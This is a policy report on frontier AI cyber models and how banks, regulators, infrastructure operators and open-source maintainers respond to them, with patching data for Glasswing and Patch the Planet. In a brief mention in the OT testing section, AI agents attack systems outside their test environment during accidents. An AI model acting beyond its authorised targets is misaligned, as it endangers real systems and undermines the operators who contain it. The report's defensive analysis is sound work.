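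By December banks were growing frustrated at having to pay AI companies for protection against AI, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Jamie Dimon, JPMorganChase's chief executive, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists," though his bank was among the partners to whom Anthropic initially offered free usage credits. His comparison has some basis. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, along with a Chinese AI agent, to hack South Korean banks. But American developers couldn't remove the threat by withdrawing their products, because attackers can also download open-weight models.

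### What supervisors told banks to do

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* counts five chief executives. According to Bloomberg, they ran Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon was invited but couldn't attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole financial system and weren't just continuing the administration's feud with Anthropic.

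Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he described its purpose as making sure the bankers knew about the risks. There is no public sign that the meeting produced any requirements. Seven weeks later, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had still set no formal expectations.

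Canada responded similarly at first. The Bank of Canada met the country's large banks on 10 April. That month, the national bank supervisor, OSFI, emailed banks' technology chiefs a warning that named Mythos. The email became public in July through a freedom-of-information release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

In a joint statement on 15 May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, to fix vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers, and to consider automated defences and insurance. They added in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", so it is advice on how to meet operational-resilience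 rules that already bind British banks.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks. In a letter of 7 July, the head of its supervisory board asked each bank's chief executive for an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The plan had to include concrete measures, staff, money and a timetable. Banks were to speed up patching, improve their detection of intruders and check whether their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, the ECB wants them to replace systems that no longer get patches and to rehearse recovery from fast attacks on many systems at once. To free up staff, it postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February.

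The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads these demands as stronger supervisory expectations rather than new legal duties. The existing duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that requires financial firms to manage technology risks. The difference may seem small to a bank, because a supervisor that receives a poor plan can examine the bank's compliance with DORA more closely.

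When the ECB sent its letter, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, so many European banks had to plan their defence without the strongest model. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), published the same day, called for measures to give the EU timely access. It also warned that giving access to only some institutions or countries would fragment Europe's financial market. ESRB warnings are addressed to authorities and don't themselves require banks to act. MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) reports that the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

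The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators worldwide. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI was one of the most significant new risks to financial stability, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. The FSB urged firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once (Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

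By October, the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The Bank of England and the ECB were meanwhile pressing banks on their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank told the reporters that major damage to banking and markets was possible within six months.

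### The cost of patching faster

Nearly all of this advice includes faster patching, which is risky for a bank. Banks normally rank flaws by severity and test each patch before installing it, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites an estimate that it cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion.

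Frontier models undermine this routine because, according to the ESRB, they can turn a published patch into an exploit in well under a day. If a bank needs three days to test a patch for a critical system, attackers may have a working exploit for two of those days. The bank can install the patch untested and risk an outage, or stay exposed while it tests. Ranking flaws by severity also becomes less reliable, since a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

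The ECB suggests starting with internet-facing equipment. This is sensible because attackers can reach those machines first, and the bank can often test a firewall patch without touching its payment system. Starting there doesn't help much once an intruder is inside, so supervisors have good reason to emphasise recovery so heavily. A bank that can restore its systems within hours can accept a short delay to some patches.

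### Can supervisors reach the AI companies?

DORA deals with technology suppliers at two levels. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the first covers any outside company that provides cloud computing, software or data analysis to a financial firm. An AI company that sells a bank access to its model very probably qualifies. The duties at this level fall on the bank, which has to list the contract in a register, manage the risk and answer to its supervisor if the supplier fails.

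The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can also designate a supplier as "critical" and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start with the banks' registers, which show who depends on whom. A designated company faces annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections by joint teams of European and national officials. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* reports that the European authorities have about 30 staff of their own for this work.

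The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) named the first 19 critical technology providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a mix of cloud companies, data centres, network operators and financial technology firms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list. The authorities have since asked the designated companies how they are adapting to frontier AI, according to ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks*.

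The registers may understate the importance of AI suppliers. If a bank buys a security product that runs on Mythos, its register will list the security company but may omit Anthropic. The ESRB acknowledges that registers can miss suppliers further down the chain, and some financial firms don't have to keep one.

In Britain, the Treasury designates some suppliers as "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators' rules require these suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess their own compliance every year, report serious incidents and plan how to end a service in an orderly way if it has to stop. Banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers and making contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

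The Treasury designated its first critical third parties, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*, 2026). On 17 November it added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). By early December there was no sign that either regime had designated Anthropic or OpenAI.

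Both regimes cover some of the companies that supply banks with models. Google develops frontier models itself, and Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. British regulators can therefore ask Amazon whether its data centres would survive a power failure. They have much less say over Anthropic, which decides who may use Mythos and how much its safeguards allow.

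Designating Anthropic would let supervisors examine those decisions, but it wouldn't entitle any bank to the model or overturn an American export order. Designation might have produced a plan for moving customers to another model, although the 90 minutes' notice in June would have left little time to carry it out. The case for designation depends on what banks use the models for. Banks can delay a search for old flaws by a week if the model becomes unavailable, so designation would add little. If banks come to rely on one developer's model to spot intruders or approve payments around the clock, an interruption could hurt many of them on the same day, so supervisors should designate the developer before then.

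### Community banks and their vendors

Small banks pay many of the same fixed costs as large ones, and the ESRB mentions licences for security tools, specialist staff and dealing with regulators. A community bank with three branches can't spread these costs over millions of customers as JPMorganChase can. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals with frontier models mainly attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms because their defences are weaker. One bank fails and several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, but the wider financial system remains stable.

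Smaller institutions have been relying on warnings from larger banks, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. These warnings are useful when a large bank has seen the attack and is willing to talk about it, but a small bank can't learn from them that its own firewall is badly configured.

Small banks can now apply for the AI companies' lower access tiers and for OpenAI's subsidies, so getting permission to use a model is no longer their main obstacle. But many community banks rent their core systems, the software that keeps accounts and processes payments, from specialist vendors, and they usually can't read or repair the code. If a vendor uses a frontier model to search the code for flaws and then patches its own servers, all its client banks are safer, even if none of them has used the model. A small bank therefore probably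 benefits more from its vendor's access than from its own.

But vendors can close only part of the gap. They don't look after a bank's staff passwords or its customers' email, and the $1.5 million fraud that Anthropic described began with a hacked email account. A flaw that a shared vendor misses also exposes every client. The ESRB warns that vendors may be slower than banks to use frontier models for writing patches. There is little public evidence on whether the main American core-banking vendors have access to the strongest models.

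The ECB wants large banks to require faster patching in their contracts with suppliers. Community banks have far less bargaining power, but their regulators could help. American bank regulators can examine companies that run systems for banks under the Bank Service Company Act. They could ask each vendor which models it uses and how quickly it installs patches, then share the answers with the vendor's client banks.

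## How can power, water and hospital operators test these tools safely?

A small waterworks buys most of its important software from vendors and usually can't repair the code itself. If it tries a new security tool on its live network, a mistake could stop a pump or disturb the treatment of drinking water. Operators of power, water and hospital systems therefore need to test a frontier model on copies of their systems and on test equipment before they use it on live ones.

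### What is different about operational technology

Industrial controllers often run for decades. Operators frequently can't take them offline to install a patch, so known flaws can stay unpatched for years, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. Vendors also control much of this equipment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. A utility may have to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch and then for a planned outage to install it.

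Even looking for flaws can disrupt equipment. Security staff routinely probe every machine on an office network to see what software it runs. But many older industrial controllers are designed to handle only a few kinds of message from a few known machines, and a burst of unfamiliar traffic can make one freeze or restart. An AI agent that begins by exploring the network, as agents do on a cyber range, could stop a pump before finding any flaws.

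Operators also have to follow physical safety rules. Many plants have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure in a boiler gets too high. If engineers change one of these systems, they may have to retest it before the plant can restart. Hospitals generally depend on the manufacturer to supply or approve software changes for infusion pumps and patient monitors.

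The main official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that auditors may struggle to trace how a model reached a decision. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

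The guidance is voluntary and came out four months before Mythos Preview. It deals mostly with AI that helps run a plant, for instance by predicting when a generator will need repair. But most of its advice on testing and access also applies to tools that search for vulnerabilities, because they can disturb the same equipment.

### The Monterrey intrusion

An unknown attacker has already used commercial AI models against a water utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. One victim was the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area.

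The attacker compromised a large part of the utility's office network in January. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment. But Claude identified one system as linked to the plant's operational technology (OT), classified it as a valuable target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the OT was breached.

Dragos concluded that the models saved the attacker time and supplied knowledge of OT that the attacker seemed to lack, but contributed no new methods for attacking industrial systems. Utilities with weak basic security are now at more risk, because an intruder no longer needs to know what a plant's control software looks like. Dragos also argues that firewalls, patches and better passwords are no longer enough without monitoring inside the OT network. Dragos sells such monitoring, but a utility with an intruder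 in its office network would want to know whether the intruder was trying to reach the OT network.

Models have improved a great deal since January. In October, Booz Allen reported that AI models tested in an isolated OT laboratory achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The tests show what could happen by accident if an operator let a capable agent act freely on a live network, though they can't show how often similar attacks would succeed against a plant whose staff are watching.

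In November the head of Britain's NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left old weaknesses for AI to find.

### How these sectors came late to early access

In May 2026, four people familiar with the discussions told Nextgov/FCW that makers and defenders of industrial equipment had complained at roundtables and listening sessions about being left out of Project Glasswing. One said that the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest regulated water utilities in the United States, was among the organisations that met the Office of the National Cyber Director to discuss Mythos and similar threats.

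The omission is hard to explain, because in April a US government advisory had described how hackers backed by Iran disrupted industrial controls in several sectors, targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation. In Anthropic's defence, many control rooms run ordinary operating systems, so repairs by Microsoft or the Linux developers protect them too. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, asked of companies waiting for the model, "when they get it, where do they start?" Operators given access alone would have faced the same hard choice.

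Anthropic's June expansion brought in some of the missing operators and vendors. The Japanese manufacturer Hitachi joined that month. Dragos was using Mythos Preview by mid-June, and Nozomi Networks, another OT security firm, joined in July, according to Tarre (2026) in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security*. These companies started two to three and a half months after the first partners.

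That is a short delay for equipment that may wait years for a patch. The larger loss was probably in learning how to use the model. Dragos pointed out when it joined that most developers of AI tools for finding flaws had built and tested them on IT systems. It began with its own products and promised to share what it learned about how well the model worked on OT software.

### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

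On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term effort to support defenders that starts with infrastructure and open-source software. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers frontier models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect operational technology. The 11 founding partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, security firms such as Dragos and Nozomi, and two equipment makers, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The partners are meant to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems, so a waterworks would benefit if it were a customer of a partner.

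Anthropic wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", and that it would begin with a small group of providers to learn what works (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The on-site engineers may be the most useful part, since Anthropic says that infrastructure defenders face severe resource shortages.

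Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. If the partners pay, they will presumably pass the cost on to their clients, and the poorest utilities are already the least likely to hire a large consultancy.

It is also unclear how partners will test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service. If a fix goes wrong, somebody has to bear the cost. Constantin reports that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000 for OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that it launched on the same day. If the infrastructure programme has a similar limit, a utility whose pumps stop after a faulty fix may have to seek compensation from the partner that installed it.

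### Testing in four stages

The December 2025 guidance sets out a sensible order for testing. An operator starts on equipment built for tests, moves to more realistic systems outside the plant, and goes into production only after the tool has done well there. The agencies don't set pass marks or name the people who should approve each step. For a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, an operator could fill those gaps like this:

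| Stage | What to measure | When to stop | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies of code or firmware | Share of alerts that prove valid; share of known flaws the tool finds; hours needed to check an alert | Sensitive files leave by an unapproved route, or alerts pile up faster than staff can check them | Head of security and the engineer responsible for the equipment |
| 2. Replica of the plant | Share of findings that hold up on the replica; restarts, delays and other side effects | The tool touches anything outside its authorised targets, or a safety function fails | Control engineer and head of security |
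| 3. Read-only use of live data | False alarms per shift; share of staged test events the tool detects; extra load on the network | Anyone finds a route from the tool back into the plant, or false alarms distract operators | Operations manager, or head of clinical engineering in a hospital |
| 4. Changes with human approval | Share of changes that work first time; time needed to restore the old version | A reading leaves its safe range, or staff can't restore the old version in the time allowed | The manager answerable for safe operation, once the control engineer and manufacturer agree |

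**Copies of code or firmware.** Firmware is the software built into a device. The tool cannot reach the plant at this stage, but the files may still have to leave the building, because models such as Mythos run on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and advise operators to share as little sensitive data as possible with models hosted by others. A utility can remove passwords, addresses and site names first. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and accept somewhat weaker results.

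The operator can measure how much the tool misses by giving it an old version of the firmware whose flaws the manufacturer has since published. It should choose flaws published after the model's training ended, because the model may otherwise reproduce them from its training data instead of finding them in the firmware. A tool that raises few false alarms can still be poor if it finds only three of 20 known flaws.

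Operators can test these tools on a replica of the plant. The agencies suggest starting with simple test rigs, because staff can repeat tests on them quickly. Later tests should include "hardware in the loop", where a real controller runs a simulated pump or turbine. A modest replica might be a spare controller on a workbench, with the same model and firmware as the one in use. A hospital could use an infusion pump it has taken off the wards.

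The replica needs to be completely separate from the plant, because agents may attack systems outside a test, as OpenAI's and AISI's accidents in July showed. The containment guidance that CISA and the NSA helped to write in October applies here as much as in an AI laboratory. A replica can't reproduce every undocumented change that engineers have made to a plant over 20 years, so a good result justifies only a cautious next step. Public laboratories could host larger replicas for operators that can't afford one. Anthropic already has partnerships with government centres for science and engineering.

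**Read-only use of live data.** The plant sends copies of its logs and sensor readings to a separate network, where the tool examines them. CISA and its partners prefer one-way transfer, which leaves the tool with no lasting connection into the plant. The extra traffic must not slow the controllers. In their guidance's fictional example of a generator, data collection may not raise network use above 80% of capacity.

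Attacks are rare, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. If it examines 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get ten false alarms every day, while a real attack may come once in several years. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may miss a real attack. They should check the tool's output against the plant itself. In an example from CyberScoop, a model reports an abnormal compressor temperature, and staff should look at the readings on the plant floor before they act.

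This stage assumes that the plant already collects useful data about its own network, but many plants don't. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring. Lee has a commercial interest because Dragos sells such monitoring, but an AI tool still can't detect an intruder in traffic that nobody records.

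In the last stage, the model drafts a patch or a firewall rule. An engineer tests it on the replica, the responsible manager approves it, and staff install it during an outage, keeping a copy of the old version. The model never has a password for a controller.

The agencies allow for AI that changes control logic, provided people can intervene, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. There is little reason to take that risk when patching, because human approval may add only a few hours to a patch that has to wait months for an outage anyway.

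Those hours could matter during an attack, so an operator could try a few reversible actions on the replica, such as cutting the link between the office network and the plant, and then approve them in advance.

If a change fails, operators shouldn't count on running the plant by hand for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The last stage should therefore measure how long it takes to restore the old version.

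### What 200 alerts would cost

In this made-up example, a regional water company runs a tool over copies of its firmware and gets 200 alerts. An engineer needs four hours to check each one, and 60% prove valid.

- Checking takes 200 × 4 = 800 hours, or 20 weeks for one person working full time.
- 120 of the alerts are real flaws and 80 are false. The false ones use up 320 hours.
- An engineer who can spare one day a week would need 100 weeks, nearly two years.

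Suppose 30 of the 120 flaws are in ordinary computers that staff can restart overnight. The other 90 are in equipment that has to keep running, and for 30 of those the manufacturer no longer issues patches. That leaves 60 patches waiting for an outage. If the company has one outage a year with time to install and test 40 patches, the other 20 wait until the following year. Fewer patches would be needed if one firmware update fixed several flaws, as often happens.

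If an operator can install patches only during a yearly outage, a patch that becomes ready at a random time waits six months on average. In July, AISI estimated that frontier models led open-weight models by about that long. A water company that got early access on the first day could therefore easily lose its head start waiting for the next outage.

A more accurate tool wouldn't shorten the checking. If 90% of the alerts were valid, the engineer would still spend 800 hours checking them and then have 180 flaws to fix. A replica on which the tool could demonstrate each flaw might help far more. If it cut the checking time from four hours per alert to one, the total would fall to 200 hours, or five weeks.

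The company can also choose what to check first, which is one answer to Kaiser's question. If 40 of the alerts concern equipment that an attacker could reach from the internet or the office network, checking those takes four weeks. For the 30 flaws without a patch, staff can disconnect the device or put it behind a firewall that passes only the messages the device needs. They can do this without waiting for the manufacturer, and it also protects the device against flaws that nobody has found yet.

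### A small utility with no security staff

A town waterworks with three employees can't spend 800 hours checking alerts. A consultant would charge $120,000 for that work, assuming a rate of $150 an hour. According to StateScoop, Anthropic in June offered smaller state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $100,000 each in credits for using Claude, and large special districts that support power and water may also be accepted. OpenAI has its own subsidies. Credits pay for the model, but the waterworks would still need somebody to judge the results.

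More than 100 technology, security and financial firms signed an open letter in the summer calling for wider access to defensive AI for infrastructure operators. Advisers at IANS replied that the harder task was preparing operators to use it, through training, partnerships and better basic security (IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026)). CSET's 2024 workshop report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, had already found that unequal resources affect which operators can adopt AI, and recommended help with money, data and staff. Operators need that help more urgently now because better models give them more to check after each run.

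A small utility should probably start without AI. Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). An operator can find these weaknesses without Mythos. It can list every device that outsiders can reach, disconnect those that don't need a connection, and change the passwords on the rest. Separating the networks may take a contractor a few days.

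CISA's newest advice is similar. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) reports on a guide to defending against attackers who use AI to break into networks at machine speed. According to its summary, operators should keep patching known flaws and correct weak configurations, which these attackers look for.

Practising manual operation is also cheap, and it helps against any kind of attack. But it is becoming harder because many power and water operators are losing skilled staff to retirement, as CyberScoop notes. A utility could ask a retiring employee to write down how to run the plant without its control software, then have the remaining staff try out the instructions.

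### Should vendors and service providers hold the access instead?

A common argument is that small utilities should never need a frontier model, because their suppliers can use one for them. Anthropic has built its infrastructure programme on this idea. Since August it has also offered Mythos 5 through partners' security tools, including some that hospitals and utilities use (ThaiCERT).

The case for giving equipment manufacturers access, so they can find flaws in their own products, is as strong as it is for community banks' vendors. The manufacturer has the source code, a test bench and engineers who understand the product. A small utility with an ordinary subscription would get little from it, because Anthropic's public models block most cyber work (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)).

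But a manufacturer that searches its own code won't notice that a town has connected a controller to the internet with the factory password. The attacks on American water systems exploited mistakes of that kind. Manufacturers may also be slow to patch old equipment, because a serious flaw in a 20-year-old controller embarrasses them and gives customers a reason to buy a new one. Some have gone out of business and can't write patches at all.

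A service provider can examine each site's settings, which covers much of what the manufacturer misses. But if one provider has remote access to 300 waterworks, an attacker who compromises it could reach all of them. The one-way transfer that CISA and its partners recommend would reduce this risk. Each waterworks would send out its configuration files and logs, the provider would return written recommendations, and someone on site would make the changes.

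It makes sense, then, for manufacturers to search their own products for vulnerabilities and for service providers to check local settings. Small utilities could share a provider through their state government or an industry association. More than half of US states have already received models and technical support from Anthropic, so some may be able to organise this. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include measures to enable AI defences in OT. Public funding for shared providers would help, because free credits don't cover a provider's fee.

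The December 2025 guidance tells operators to ask vendors what AI their products contain, where it runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection, and how the operator can turn it off. A utility's contract could also require the vendor to report any serious flaw it finds promptly, even before a patch exists, and to give a date for the patch. The utility should also keep the right to refuse or postpone a change, because its on-site staff may know about problems that a remote vendor can't see, such as a backup pump that has been taken apart for repair.

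## Has early access made systems safer?

Early access has led to the discovery of many flaws, but far fewer have been fixed, and nobody has yet shown that it has reduced attacks. These outcomes need separate evidence because a flaw may be found but never fixed, and fixing it prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have exploited it.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview.

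| Step | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Suspected flaws the model rated serious | 6,202 | 27% of all suspected flaws |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those the model rated serious |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | |
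| Serious flaws patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. They tried to reproduce each reported flaw and reassessed its severity. Of the 1,752 they checked, 165 were not real and 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. In April, human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two samples may differ, but the larger one suggests the model overrates severity fairly often.

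Anthropic also projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It assumed that 62.4% of the 6,202 reports the model rated serious would be confirmed as serious, the same share as in the checked sample. The projection is reliable only if the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. If Anthropic sent the most convincing reports for checking first, the true number is lower.

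Not all of the 530 reported flaws had been through this process. Some maintainers asked for reports straight away, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 without outside checking. The 530 include 175 of these that the model rated serious, so about a third of the total had only the model's severity rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

The 14% patch rate is an early count, taken while most maintainers were still within the 90 days that Anthropic allowed them. It may also miss some fixes, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

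### The count in November

By 2 November the model-generated list had grown to 37,966 suspected flaws. Reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks individual flaws, had 7,349 entries, of which 217 were marked as fixed.

The sharpest outside criticism is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Project Glasswing since April. He counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the other entries.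 Maintainers had received 4,866 reports of flaws they had not yet fixed, and Anthropic had yet to send 193. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. But on 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a much higher figure from Anthropic of 12%, or 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Neither figure comes with an explanation of the difference.

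The ledger's count of fixes is probably too low. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Maintainers often publish a CVE together with the patch. Even on the higher figure, seven out of eight reported flaws had no confirmed patch. The November counts include flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared with May's 75 to measure progress on serious ones.

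Garrity also doubts the 94.2% accuracy rate, because he can't tell how Anthropic counts duplicates and withdrawn reports. The dashboard gives another reason for doubt. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed reports rose by 1,368 but the number of confirmed flaws rose by 1,433. That can happen only if Anthropic changed some earlier verdicts or its counting method. There may be a good reason for the change, but the August rate of 91.4% and the November rate may not measure quite the same thing.

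### Companies that repaired their own code

Glasswing's partners mostly searched software they controlled, and they seem to have done much better. In the May update, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

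These are counts of discoveries, and Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed. Mozilla's result is stronger evidence because it counts fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most copies of Firefox update themselves, so these fixes will have reached most users soon after the release. Anthropic also reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches.

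A company that owns its code can assign staff to repair it, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. So a good deal of repair work didn't need a restricted model, though Opus 4.7 may have missed flaws that Mythos Preview would have found. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which also suggests that owners can work fast, although that count may include many issues that an outsider wouldn't call vulnerabilities.

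### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives comparable figures for open-source work, much of it done through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. By November, 65 projects had taken part. The work had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches.

Maintainers therefore accepted a patch for up to 24% of the findings, compared with the 4% or 12% that Anthropic's figures imply for reported flaws. The most likely reason is that OpenAI and Trail of Bits develop and test a patch before asking the maintainer to review it, and accepting a good patch takes much less time than writing one. Reviewers with 65 projects can also give each more attention than reviewers with 680.

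The comparison has limits. OpenAI doesn't break its findings down by severity, so many could be minor. It describes them as "surfaced for validation", which means some may be false. If so, the share of real flaws with an accepted patch is higher than 24%. An accepted patch may also wait weeks for the project's next release. Neither company publishes how many computers now run the repaired version, which is the number that matters most to a hospital or a bank.

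### Where the work piles up

Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". According to the dashboard, reviewers checked about 20 reports a day between late August and early November, while the models added almost nine new suspected flaws for every one checked. At 20 a day, reviewing the 31,590 reports still unchecked on 2 November would take more than four years.

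Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. Its OSS Scanner sends projects that sign up reports that no person has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The company has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. The checking still has to be done, but by projects that often depend on volunteers instead of by a rich company.

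Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices. In November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. He and his colleagues had dealt with 25 of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as public. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity, so 24% were valid, far below 94.2% accuracy. They had to read all 25 to learn that none was serious. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so few real flaws were left to find, and other projects may get much more from their reports.

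Several maintainers told Anthropic as early as May that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. The request is reasonable, since a hurried patch can break the program or fix only part of the flaw. But slower reporting also leaves flaws unpatched for longer, and somebody else may find them in the meantime.

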